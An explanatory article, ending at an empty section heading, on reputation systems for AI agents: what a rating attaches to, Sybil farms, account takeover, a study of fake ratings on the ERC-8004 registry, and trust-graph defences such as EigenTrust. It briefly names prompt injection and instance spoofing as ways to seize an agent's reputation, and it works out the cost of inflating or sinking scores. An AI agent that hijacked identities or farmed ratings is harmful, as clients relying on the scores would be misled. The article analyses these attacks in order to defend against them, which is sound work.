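# Reputation systems for autonomous AI agents: fake identities, stolen accounts and what a rating is attached to

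## How a reputation system works, and what is rated when the rated party is an AI agent

A reputation system collects reports of past behaviour, combines them and shows the result to people or software choosing a partner. Online marketplaces made such systems familiar. In eBay's early version, buyer and seller could each rate the other plus one, zero or minus one after a sale, and the site displayed the running total beside a screen name, which could be a pseudonym. Two strangers who would never trade with each other again still had some reason to deal fairly, because their future trading partners would see their totals.

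AI agents are now entering such markets as buyers and sellers. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that takes actions, such as buying, messaging or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and could be held responsible for it. In January 2026, Mastercard began letting some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government. The framework also describes Project NANDA at MIT, which is assembling a registry that would include signals of each listed agent's accuracy, timeliness and past incidents.

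### From identifier to decision

Suppose a furniture maker's purchasing agent needs a supply contract translated from Polish. It finds two translation services, A and B, each run by an agent it has never dealt with.

Before the purchasing agent arrived, a registry had issued each service an identifier, which is the name, address or number under which clients file their ratings. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) separates the identifier, a unique string, from the attributes attached to it, such as safety certificates or past incidents. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular plane to its maintenance and incident history. Some registries, including those built to the Ethereum standard ERC-8004, let anyone create an identifier without proving who they are.

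After each job, the client files a report. In human markets, many buyers never do this, and unhappy ones keep quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. A client agent can file automatically after every job, so fewer reports should go missing, but they can still be dishonest. Sellers can still agree to praise each other, and a client can still threaten a bad score to get a discount.

Then the registry combines the reports, and here the arithmetic decides who wins. Say that A has 40 reports, 38 of them good, and B has three, all good. If the registry subtracts bad reports from good ones, A leads by 36 to 3. If it shows the share of good reports, B leads by 100% to 95%. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, an economic model of agent markets, keep two quantities apart for this reason: the level of a reputation (how favourable the evaluations are) and its maturity (how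 much evidence stands behind them). A registry that wants a single number can add one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad report to every record before taking the share:

score = (good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

A now scores 39/42, about 93%, and B scores 4/5, or 80%. A newcomer with no reports starts at 50%. Written reviews are harder to combine. Reid and colleagues warn that a language model summarising them tends to give praise more weight than criticism.

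Finally, someone acts on the result. The purchasing agent might hire A, try B on a short document first, or withhold part of the fee until a second service has checked the translation. Whichever it hires will receive another report, so a high score leads to more work, which produces more evidence.

### The two jobs of a rating

A rating helps buyers choose good partners, and it gives the rated party a reason to behave well. These functions address two problems, which *Reputation feedback and trust in online platforms* describes in economists' terms. Under adverse selection, the seller knows something about quality that the buyer cannot inspect, as when a host lists a defective flat. Under moral hazard, quality depends on what the seller does unobserved. Service A might be bad at Polish legal vocabulary, or it might be competent but have an operator who secretly runs a cheaper model on long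 contracts because few clients check page thirty.

A rating can help people choose if it predicts how the rated party will perform, even if the rated party doesn't fear a bad rating. A crash-test score, for example, is useful to a car buyer even though it can't motivate the car, as long as the car on sale matches the one tested.

A rating deters bad behavior only if whoever decides how to behave also suffers when the record worsens. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as a kind of capital, valuable because it attracts future business. The owner can preserve it by working honestly or exploit it by cheating once on a large job. In conventional markets, a cheat faces more than a lost reputation, because the platform may hold verified business documents and payment details, and can exclude the cheat or support a legal claim. If the party behind an agent can easily abandon the agent's identity,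 losing the reputation may be a small penalty and nearly the only one.

A sanction can also fall on the wrong party. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If each twin is content as long as one of them prospers, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's wrongs and take the penalty while Betty carries on. Ratings have the same weakness, because a bad rating on an identifier deters only those who lose something by it.

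The operator of a commercial agent usually makes the decisions that matter most to clients, such as which model to run and how much checking to pay for, and loses sales when the agent's score falls. But during a task, agents also make many choices that no human reviews. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to reach both the responsible humans and the AI systems themselves. "Thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity would sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own, so that penalties could influence the systems directly. They argue that capable agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, and so will adjust to penalties too.

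That is plausible for a long-running agent that can look up its own score and needs a good one to finish its task. It is much less plausible for an agent that someone starts for a single job and then deletes. A bad rating can still improve the next such agent, but only if the operator reads it and changes something.

### What earned the rating

Service A's 38 good reports are the joint product of several parts, any of which could carry a record of its own.

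The weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and identical copies of them can run in many places at once. Ordinary software around the weights feeds the model its task, turns its output into actions and gives it tools. The model also receives standing instructions about how to do the work. Memory is whatever the agent stores between jobs, such as a glossary of one client's preferred terms. The operator pays for all this and can change it. A credential is a key, token or signed certificate that lets its holder act under the identifier.

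Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, divide the bundle differently, into the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. They warn that people who confuse these will choose the wrong safeguards. For example, a certificate for a running process proves that the process is a trusted program but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. Chan and colleagues use a smaller basic unit, the instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. They point out that an investigator could file the same incident under the instance, the user, one version of the system or every version. The same bad translation could therefore count against a single session or against a model with millions of users.

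According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs present to online services. If a rating system files reports by key, two unrelated agents that use the same key will share a reputation.

Suppose that within a week, the operator of service A replaces its weights with those of a cheaper model, the service gets new instructions, and someone wipes its memory. The operator then sells the service, and a thief copies the new owner's key. The registry would still list the same identifier, with 38 good reports out of 40 and a score of 93%.

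Replacing an agent's model or software is often ordinary engineering. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) designed an agent to survive such changes. In one live case they moved an established agent to another computer, switched its model and surrounding software from Codex to Claude, and changed the chat application through which people reached it. The agent kept its identity record, memory, code version and task history. Zhao and Zhao count it as the same agent because they define an agent by its identity, memory and code, and treat the model as replaceable. That definition is sensible for an owner who does not want to lose unfinished work, but poor for a client relying on old ratings, because the agent may behave differently after the switch. Zhao and Zhao say their results do not show that its behaviour stays the same.

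An agent can also change without anyone replacing a part. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that resumed a conversation and seemed to continue it appropriately, but identified themselves as the underlying model or software instead of the character their operator had assigned. The experiments cover one model family on one software setup, so they don't show how common the fault is elsewhere.

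### Five events, and how firms compare

Five events can separate a record from whatever earned it.

| Event | What happens | Nearest case for a human seller or a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Someone runs another agent from the same weights, instructions or memory | Nobody can copy a person; a firm can open a branch, but must hire and train for it |
| Upgrade | The operator changes the weights, software or instructions and keeps the identifier | A person learns new habits; a firm replaces staff or suppliers |
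| Sale | The owner passes the identifier and its record to a buyer | A trader sells a shop account; a firm changes owners and keeps its brand |
| Theft | Someone takes control of the identifier without the owner's consent | A criminal hijacks a seller's account or poses as a firm |
| Restart | The operator drops the identifier and returns under a new one | A trader opens a fresh account; a firm closes and its owners start another |

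An upgrade doesn't have to improve the agent, so the switch to a cheaper model on Monday counts as one. A restart, as the table uses the word, gives the agent a blank record, and researchers call it whitewashing when the operator does it to escape a bad one. Engineers also say "restart" when they only stop a program and launch it again, which doesn't change the identifier.

Businesses have long had to deal with most of this. A restaurant keeps its stars when the chef leaves. A corporation, as Arbel and colleagues observe, persists even if every part of it changes, and a court can hold it responsible without identifying the employee who did wrong. So the fact that a name can stay the same while everything behind it changes is not enough reason to give up on reputation.

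The difference is partly one of speed and effort. A firm needs months to replace its whole workforce, and its customers will probably hear about it, while an agent's operator may need to edit only one line in a settings file. Ratings can change only as fast as clients finish jobs and report on them. Selling a company also usually leaves contracts and public filings behind, whereas selling an agent's identity may involve little more than handing over a key. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. They did not measure this, but starting a copy is almost certainly easier.

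Copying an agent is faster than opening a branch office and also different in kind, since a branch has its own address and manager. Zhao and Zhao point out that when someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier, so a client cannot tell from the name which one did the earlier work. Their remedy allows only one copy at a time to hold the authority to act. It depends on the copies cooperating, and they say it does not cover a malicious copy with working credentials. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an alternative, which is to number every instance separately. It also notes that an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents it creates, and unless somebody links their identifiers to the parent's, the reports would be spread across several records with little in each.

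### Manufactured trust and seized trust

A Sybil identity is one of several identities that the same party secretly controls. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Reid and colleagues give a minimal example in which a malicious agent holds identities A, B, C and D, and uses the first three to report good dealings with D. A stranger who checks D then sees good reports from three customers who do not exist. A Sybil farm is a large set of such identities run together, usually to produce ratings, votes or traffic. Because the definition requires secrecy, a company that openly runs a thousand agents is not running a Sybil farm. A high number of agents per owner, such as researchers found on the agent social network Moltbook, does not prove that a farm exists.

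The formula from the translation example offers little protection against fake identities. It lowers the score of a service with few reports, but an operator can use fake identities to file more. An operator who registers 40 identities and has each file one good report raises a brand-new service's score to 41/42, or about 98%, which is higher than the honest service's 93%.

Account takeover (the theft in the table) means gaining control of an existing identity without its owner's consent. An attacker can steal the credential, or leave it with the owner and plant instructions in text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues point out that either attack can succeed without changing the underlying model, so a check on the weights would find nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues describe a related attack, "instance spoofing", in which an attacker attaches a genuine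 ID to their own instance.

A farm builds its reputation from false reports, so an investigator can look for reviewers who share an owner or who never paid for a job. A takeover seizes a reputation that someone else earned, so the old reports are still true but describe the previous operator. Whoever seizes service A starts with its 93% score. If every new client is cheated and reports it, the score takes seven reports to fall below the 80% that service B has from three reports, reaching 39/49, or 79.6%. The thief would have longer if victims reported slowly or not at all.

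An attacker can also combine the two attacks. Reid and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises other parties' agents can use them as a Sybil farm whose members have separate owners and honest histories.

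## What a public register of agent ratings contains, and what it costs to fake one

Anyone can read every rating filed under ERC-8004, so it is possible to see what such attacks look like in practice. Teams from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote the standard, according to Taiko, a blockchain project that adopted it. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 but is still formally a draft.

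Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. It also runs small programs called smart contracts. Users act through addresses, which work like account numbers, each controlled by a secret key. A person can generate thousands of addresses for free but pays a fee for every entry written to the ledger. The ERC-8004 contracts also run on blockchains with lower fees, including BNB Chain and Base.

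### Three registers and a way to pay

To list translation service A, for example, its operator calls the identity register, which assigns the next free number and issues a token for it. Whoever holds the token controls the entry and can sell it, along with its ratings. The operator can link the entry to a registration file with the service's name, a description and the web addresses where other agents can reach it, or leave the link empty.

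Once the furniture maker's purchasing agent has its translation, it can file a rating in the reputation register as a client. The rating is a number, such as 95, with one or two tags for what the number measures, such as "quality". The agent can add a link to a longer file describing the task and the payment. The contract stores the number and the tags, while the link goes into the ledger's event log. If the reviewer withdraws the rating, the contract marks it as withdrawn but doesn't erase it. Anyone can attach a reply, so service A could answer a complaint by showing that it gave a refund.

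Almost anyone can rate an agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the contract blocks only the agent's owner and any address the owner has authorised to manage the entry. A reviewer doesn't have to register, deposit money or show that it ever hired the agent.

In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a service that accepted a job also authorised the client to rate it. A later draft from Ethereum kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contract now in use has neither rule. Authorisation would have kept strangers from leaving bad ratings on a competitor's record, although operators could still have approved their own fake clients. Without the score limit, the same field can hold a quality score, a response time or a sum of money.

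The contract doesn't store an official score for each agent. To get an average, a program must name the reviewers to include, and it can also filter by tag. The contract then returns the mean of the matching ratings. The designers required a list of reviewers because an average over everybody is easy to flood with fakes, and they expected outside services to work out which reviewers deserve attention. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes one such service, the company's website for browsing the register. The site ignores values outside 0 to 100, skips tags that don't look like scores, averages the rest by tag and penalises ratings from addresses with little history. Another site could apply different rules to the same ratings and give the same agent a different score.

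The validation register is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. The owner names a checker and supplies the inputs and outputs of a job, and the checker posts a result from 0 to 100. The checker might repeat the job, verify a mathematical proof of the computation or rely on a secure chip. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, AgentChain's builders describe a version for computing tasks that ran on a test network. A worker locks up collateral, anyone can dispute the result for about a day, the loser of a dispute forfeits the collateral, and the register receives 100 or 0. Xiong and colleagues found no validation register in use on the three main networks they studied, so clients there had only ratings.

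ERC-8004 doesn't cover payment, but a reviewer can attach a receipt from x402, a standard that lets software pay for an online service within an ordinary web request. When an agent requests a translation, for example, the server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment, which an intermediary checks and settles on a blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025, and the x402 Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over its governance in April 2026, according to *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with figures to September 2026. Shen and colleagues traced 432,913 payments through one x402 contract on Base and found a median of $0.0012.

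### What the register held in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 ratings recorded on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base from the January launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
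| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for filing one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study counts an agent as functional if its registration file is valid and lists at least one service. The figures of 3%, 4% and 15% may therefore be too high, because a listed service might not do what its operator advertises. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no link to a file. BNB Chain had many valid files, but 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on that chain, used the same stock description of a trading agent.

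Some empty entries have an innocent explanation. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, which looks like a company signing up its users. Still, the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents a client could hire. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, OB-David counted 34,019 agents on Ethereum by 9 June and found that about 95% had no client feedback. Readers replied that agents may be judging one another elsewhere without writing to the ledger, but a stranger consulting the register can't see any such judgments.

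Xiong and colleagues looked for evidence of real transactions in the files that reviewers had linked to their ratings. They counted a rating as having evidence if the file gave a payment reference or identified a task. This test was lenient, because the contract never checks whether a payment reference is genuine. It also did not separate good reviewers from suspect ones. On Base, flagged reviewers filed 92.6% of the ratings that came with a payment reference and 92.6% of the ratings that came with nothing.

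The researchers then looked for payments that reviewers had made but not mentioned. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a USDC payment of the type that x402 uses. The others may have tried a free service, paid by other means or paid from a different address, so a client reading their ratings cannot tell whether they invented the jobs they rated.

Even the honest ratings are hard to combine. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some clients apparently marked out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 5 could be a top mark from one client and a very low mark from another. The designers suggest filtering by tag, but that doesn't help when clients use different scales under the same tag. Xiong and colleagues also compared 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100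 on BNB Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.05).

### The price of a better score

Say that service A has ten ratings averaging 80, and its operator wants an average of 90. The ten ratings add up to 800. Eleven ratings averaging 90 would have to add up to 990, so a single extra rating of 190 is enough. In general, with n existing ratings, a mean of m and a target of t, the attacker files one rating of

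v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

A long honest record offers little protection, because the contract accepts values as large as 10^38. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would take that mean to zero.

A scorer can prevent this by counting anything above 100 as 100. The operator of service A then has to file several perfect ratings. Each is 10 points above the target of 90, and each of the ten existing ratings is on average 10 points below it, so ten perfect ratings are needed. The general formula, rounded up to a whole number, is

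k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

A longer record does help here, since k grows with n, but few agents have one. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Chain and 4.3 on Base. An agent whose only rating is 80 needs one perfect rating to reach 90. Among agents with ratings on a 0 to 100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on every chain needed one perfect rating, and that between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

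Damaging a high score is easier still. If service A had ten ratings averaging 95, a rival could lower the mean to 86.4 by filing a single zero.

The attacker's only unavoidable expense is the ledger fee. At the median fee on Base, $0.0027, ten perfect ratings cost less than three cents. The 40 fake clients who raised a new translation service to 98% in the earlier example would cost about eleven cents, though the attacker would also need to make the small effort of putting money in each address. The attacker may not even need fake clients, because one address can rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

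Xiong and colleagues compared that fee with what agents earn. Among agents on Base with at least one x402 payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, about 259 times the cost of a rating. The comparison is rough. Real earnings could be higher, because the figure leaves out payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments made through an escrow service. But the $0.70 is an agent's total traceable income, not the profit from a better score, and a better score earns nothing if clients ignore the register. The study doesn't show that anyone lost money by trusting a fake rating.

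There is little to steal at these sums. The danger is that the fee for a rating does not depend on the value of the work. If companies began awarding $5,000 contracts based on these scores, a fake rating on Base would still cost a fraction of a cent.

### Who paid the reviewers' first fee

A new address holds no coins, so somebody must send it some before it can pay to file a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same sender, directly or through another reviewer, and flagged them as likely Sybils. They joined groups across the three chains in the same way.

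An honest reviewer could be flagged for using a popular exchange, a company where people buy digital coins. When customers withdraw coins to new addresses, the coins come from the exchange's own wallet, so many strangers share the same sender. The researchers excluded senders that were smart contracts, because these are often shared infrastructure, but they don't mention excluding exchanges, which commonly pay out from ordinary addresses. They also don't mention excluding platforms that give each new user a little money for fees, so an honest reviewer could be flagged for accepting that money too.

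The method can also miss farms. A careful operator could withdraw coins from several exchanges and never link the addresses. An operator who pays through a smart contract also escapes the funding rule. The clearest farm in the study did this on Base, where one party funded 80 addresses through a single contract. Each address gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The researchers found this group by examining how reviewers behaved.

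A group's behaviour is a better guide to what it was doing than its funding, and behaviour differs between chains. On Ethereum, one sender funded nine reviewers who filed 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were perfect scores. Removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points where agents had other ratings, and by almost 16 points for agents that listed a working service. This pattern is consistent with operators promoting their own agents.

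BNB Chain, by contrast, had only 76 reviewers. The 45 that were flagged (59.2%) filed 96.3% of the ratings. Twenty reviewers with a common sender filed 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Most of those ratings were 70, which seems low if the aim was to promote the agents. Removing the flagged ratings raised scores on the chain by a median of 9 points.

On Base, removing them barely changed the median. But of the 28,592 rated agents, 11,800 had no link to a registration file, so clients could not find a service to call through the register, and praise would not win these agents customers. Their ratings could have come from an automated scoring service working through the whole list, or from people creating activity in the hope of a later reward. Xiong and colleagues write of "automated reputation seeding".

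The percentages are best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt, not as a measure of fraud, because a shared source of funds doesn't prove that one party secretly controls the addresses. Doubt about independence is still a serious problem for a client choosing a translator. If one company runs twenty reviewing addresses, even openly, their reviews give the client only that company's opinion.

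### Growth since May

By 1 September 2026, Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 calls to file a rating. Those ratings came from 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 each. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses had filed 29,626 ratings. On Gnosis, a smaller chain, one address had filed every rating.

Compared with May, registrations on BNB Chain had more than tripled, from 90,145 to 324,450, but the number of ratings had risen by only 182, so almost none of the new agents there had a reputation. On Base, Shen and colleagues found 5.7 ratings for every registration, which implies a total of about 460,000 ratings, nearly four times as many as in May.

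Shen and colleagues also noticed that people inflate the count of agents in more than one way. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each. The researchers think this fits people who create many addresses in the hope of collecting free tokens, which blockchain projects sometimes give to early users. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would restrain the Avalanche accounts but have no effect on BNB Chain, where people can discard one address and create another.

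### The designers' answer and six proposed repairs

In the later draft, the standard's designers conceded that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents. They described their contribution as making "signals public" in a shared format, and expected "many players" to build reputation systems on top, for example by deciding which reviewers to trust. On this view, testing the register by averaging over all reviewers uses it in a way its designers warned against.

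Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the intention, and they sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper after hearing back. They object that outside scorers must work with the same poor data. The designers have the better case on the arithmetic, since any competent scorer can cap values at 100, set revenue figures aside and count each reviewer once. But no scorer can establish afterwards whether a job took place if nobody recorded it. A scorer can discard doubtful ratings, but that would leave 86.8% of rated agents on Base with no ratings.

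The study makes six recommendations, which its authors have not yet built or tested:

1. The standard should define one test for whether an entry is a live agent. Search tools should hide entries that fail it, and attach no reputation to them.
2. Each tag should have a fixed unit, range and direction, and there should be one standard tag for an overall rating.
3. The contract should offer a safer summary. It would use a median or a trimmed mean (an average that ignores the most extreme values), cap each rating, limit what any one reviewer can contribute and give weight to the number of distinct reviewers with evidence.
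4. Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Failing that, the register should at least report how many ratings have evidence and how many don't.
5. Influence should cost more when more money depends on the score. Reviewers could put up a stake, a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating, or ratings could count in proportion to the payments behind them.
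6. The standard should come with a default Sybil filter. This would group reviewers by source of funds or by verified identity, cap the influence of each group and stop an owner's whole group from rating the owner's agent.

The changes to tags and live entries would make the register easier to read and have few drawbacks. The other changes are harder to assess. Using a median stops the single rating of 190 from distorting the score, but it protects no better than a capped mean against an attacker who submits many ratings. If all ten of service A's ratings are 80, adding ten fake ratings of 100 raises the median to 90. A capped mean would also rise to 90, and the attack costs less than three cents in either case.

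Requiring a payment adds little to the cost of faking a rating if a payment of any size qualifies. The median x402 payment that Shen and colleagues measured was smaller than the fee for filing a rating on Base, and an operator who pays its own agent gets most of the money back. So the rating system would have to take the size of the payment, or of a stake, into account. A stake also requires someone to settle disputes. That is manageable when a computer can repeat the job and compare the results, but two competent translators may disagree about whether a translation of a Polish contract deserved 60 or 90.

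The default filter could do the most to counter farms, but also the most harm. When a study groups reviewers by their source of funds, an honest reviewer who shares an exchange with strangers makes a percentage slightly wrong. If the filter capped the influence of each source, all of that exchange's customers would together count as one reviewer. Grouping reviewers by verified identity avoids this, but some organisation would have to vouch for each reviewer, and the register would no longer be open to anyone with an address.

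## Ratings computed from who vouches for whom

Members of a network could verify one another instead of relying on one organisation to verify reviewers. A scoring program would weigh each rating by who vouches for the reviewer, who vouches for those vouchers, and so on. It would use a trust graph, in which the points are identities and the links are vouching, ratings or payments between them. Computer scientists have studied such graphs since the 1990s, mostly for encrypted email, file sharing and social networks, and have proved some fairly exact limits on what vouching can do.

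### Telling strangers apart

The best-known limit comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur considers participants who know each other only through messages, under assumptions that favour the defenders: every message arrives, nobody can jam the network and nobody can break the encryption. Each participant presents an identity, such as a cryptographic key that no one else can forge. A client can use a key to recognise a supplier it has dealt with before, but it can't tell from the keys alone whether two of them belong to different suppliers.

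Without an authority to check identities, two identities can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one participant could not do alone. A system might make every applicant solve a hard puzzle within a minute, or store a large file of random data. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the test has to be easy enough for a phone, a computer as powerful as 1,000 phones can get 1,000 identities. If the system tests applicants one after another instead of all at once, the attacker can use the same computer for each puzzle and collect identities without limit.

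Vouching doesn't prevent fake identities. Suppose a system admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch. An attacker who gets q identities past the members' test can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members test applicants at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer can gain extra identities by showing a different one to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

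Douceur concluded that a system without an authority can keep out fake identities only if all members have nearly equal resources, all members test all identities at the same time, and the number of members vouching for each newcomer exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He thought these conditions were unrealistic at large scale. They look no easier to meet with AI agents, whose operators can rent a thousand servers for an hour.

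*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* treats certification by a trusted authority as the only method that could eliminate Sybil attacks, and notes that in practice someone has to check applicants by hand or in person. The authority may be easy to overlook. Douceur pointed out that systems that identify computers by internet address depend on the organisation that assigns the addresses, which could unintentionally weaken their security by changing how it assigns them.

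A system that cannot count its participants may still be able to limit what fake ones achieve. Most later research has had this more modest aim.

### Copying the whole graph

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked which scoring rules an attacker could not exploit by adding identities. Their main negative result concerns symmetric rules, under which a member's score depends only on their position in the graph, not on their name or who is asking. A plain average of ratings is symmetric, and so is the standard form of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking a web page by the links it receives from other well-ranked pages.

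*Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) quotes the theorem: "There is no symmetric sybilproof nontrivial reputation function". "Nontrivial" excludes rules such as giving everyone the same score.

The proof works by copying the whole market. Suppose a market has twenty translation services, with service A ranked first and a dishonest service, M, ranked fifteenth. M's operator registers twenty fake services and makes them rate each other exactly as the real ones do. The ratings now form two graphs of identical shape, and the fake A has the same position in its graph as the real A has in the other. A symmetric rule has to give both the same score, so M's operator now owns a service that ties for first place, even if no honest service has made a mistake. If the operator makes nine copies of the market, ten services tie for first place and nine of them are fake.

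Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule can protect a ranking even from an attacker who can add only one identity.

The theorem doesn't apply to asymmetric rules because they start from a particular member. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent traces links outward from services it has used, it will never reach the copied market, because no link leads there.

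One such rule, maximum flow, treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. A service's score is the maximum total flow that could reach it from the client. An attacker can create any number of pipes between fake identities, but any flow that reaches them must first pass through pipes created by honest members. Loiseau lists maximum flow as safe in the sense that fake identities cannot raise the attacker's score.

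An attacker may still be able to improve its rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose the client trusts V by 5 and W by 3, and V trusts W by 4. W's score is 3 + 4 = 7, which beats V's 5. If V withdraws its rating, W falls to 3 and V moves ahead. According to the slides, maximum flow does not protect rankings, but *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes it as protecting both scores and rankings. The slides are right if the attacker can withdraw its own ratings. PathRank, which ranks members by their shortest path from the client, doesn't have this weakness, because if the shortest path to W runs through V, V is already closer to the client and ranks higher.

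DeFigueiredo and colleagues object to any system that gives each member one score for everybody to use. They prove that if such a score depends at all on other people's ratings, parties whom a client distrusts can manipulate it. They suggest that eBay could prevent this by showing ratings only after a user logs in and calculating them for that user. Although they present their argument as a correction to Cheng and Friedman, the two papers mostly agree, since Cheng and Friedman also found that some asymmetric rules resist Sybils.

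The example in DeFigueiredo and colleagues' proof also shows that such a guarantee can offer little protection. Under their rule, a client trusts anyone it can reach through a chain of sufficiently strong links. A farm of fake identities can't affect the result if no trusted member has rated any of them. But if one trusted member rates the attacker well by mistake, the client will trust every fake identity behind that link, so a useful rule has to limit the damage from an honest mistake.

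### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted members

EigenTrust limits that damage in one respect. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed it at Stanford in 2003 to help users of file-sharing networks avoid fake files. Each member i counts its good downloads from member j, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides this score by the sum of its scores for everyone it has rated, which gives c(i, j), the share of its trust that goes to j. Because the shares add up to one, nobody gains influence by handing out enormous ratings.

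The program then repeats one calculation until the scores settle:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

Here t is the list of scores and C is the table of shares. The superscript T means the program reads the table by column, so each member collects score from those who rated it. The list p names the members the designers trust in advance, and a is a number between 0 and 1. In each round, members pass on a fraction 1 − a of their scores to those they rated, and the program gives the remaining fraction a to the pre-trusted members.

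Suppose P is the checking agent of a translators' association, and p contains only P. P rates services A and B equally. B has had one good job from M and divides its trust equally between P and M. A and M rate only P. Let a be 0.2.

If P starts with all the trust, after one round P has 20% and A and B have 40% each. After the second round, P has 68%, A and B have 8% each, and M has 16%. The scores eventually settle at the values in the first row of the table. In the other rows, M has stopped rating P and has formed a ring with a Sybil identity, S, in which each gives the other all its trust.

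| Situation | P | A | B | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P pre-trusted, no ring, B rates M | 51.0% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 8.2% | – |
| P pre-trusted, ring, B rates M | 38.5% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 13.7% |
| P pre-trusted, ring, B rates only P | 55.6% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone gets an equal share of p, ring, B rates only P | 28.9% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| M pre-trusted, ring, B rates only P | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55.6% | 44.4% |

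The ring in the second row more than doubles M's score and puts M ahead of both honest services. M used to pass its trust back to P, but now the trust circulates between M and S and leaves only through the fraction a. Adding more fakes would not increase the ring's total. Even ten thousand would have to share the same 30.8%, because all of the ring's trust comes from B's one link, and the ring gets none when B drops that link.

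In the fourth row, no honest service rates M, yet M still ranks above A and B. Each identity receives an equal share of p, so the ring gains trust by adding identities. With ten Sybils instead of one, the ring would hold 11/14 of all the trust, or about 79%. This version of the rule is symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to it.

The last row uses the same ratings as the third but changes who is trusted in advance, and the honest services score zero. The defence against Sybils therefore comes from p. Somebody has to choose its members, keep attackers out and protect the members' keys from theft, which is why Stannat and colleagues don't regard EigenTrust as fully distributed. EigenTrust still saves effort, since an association that can check ten services by hand may get usable scores for thousands, but a client who distrusts the association has no reason to trust the scores.

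### When a good score buys free work

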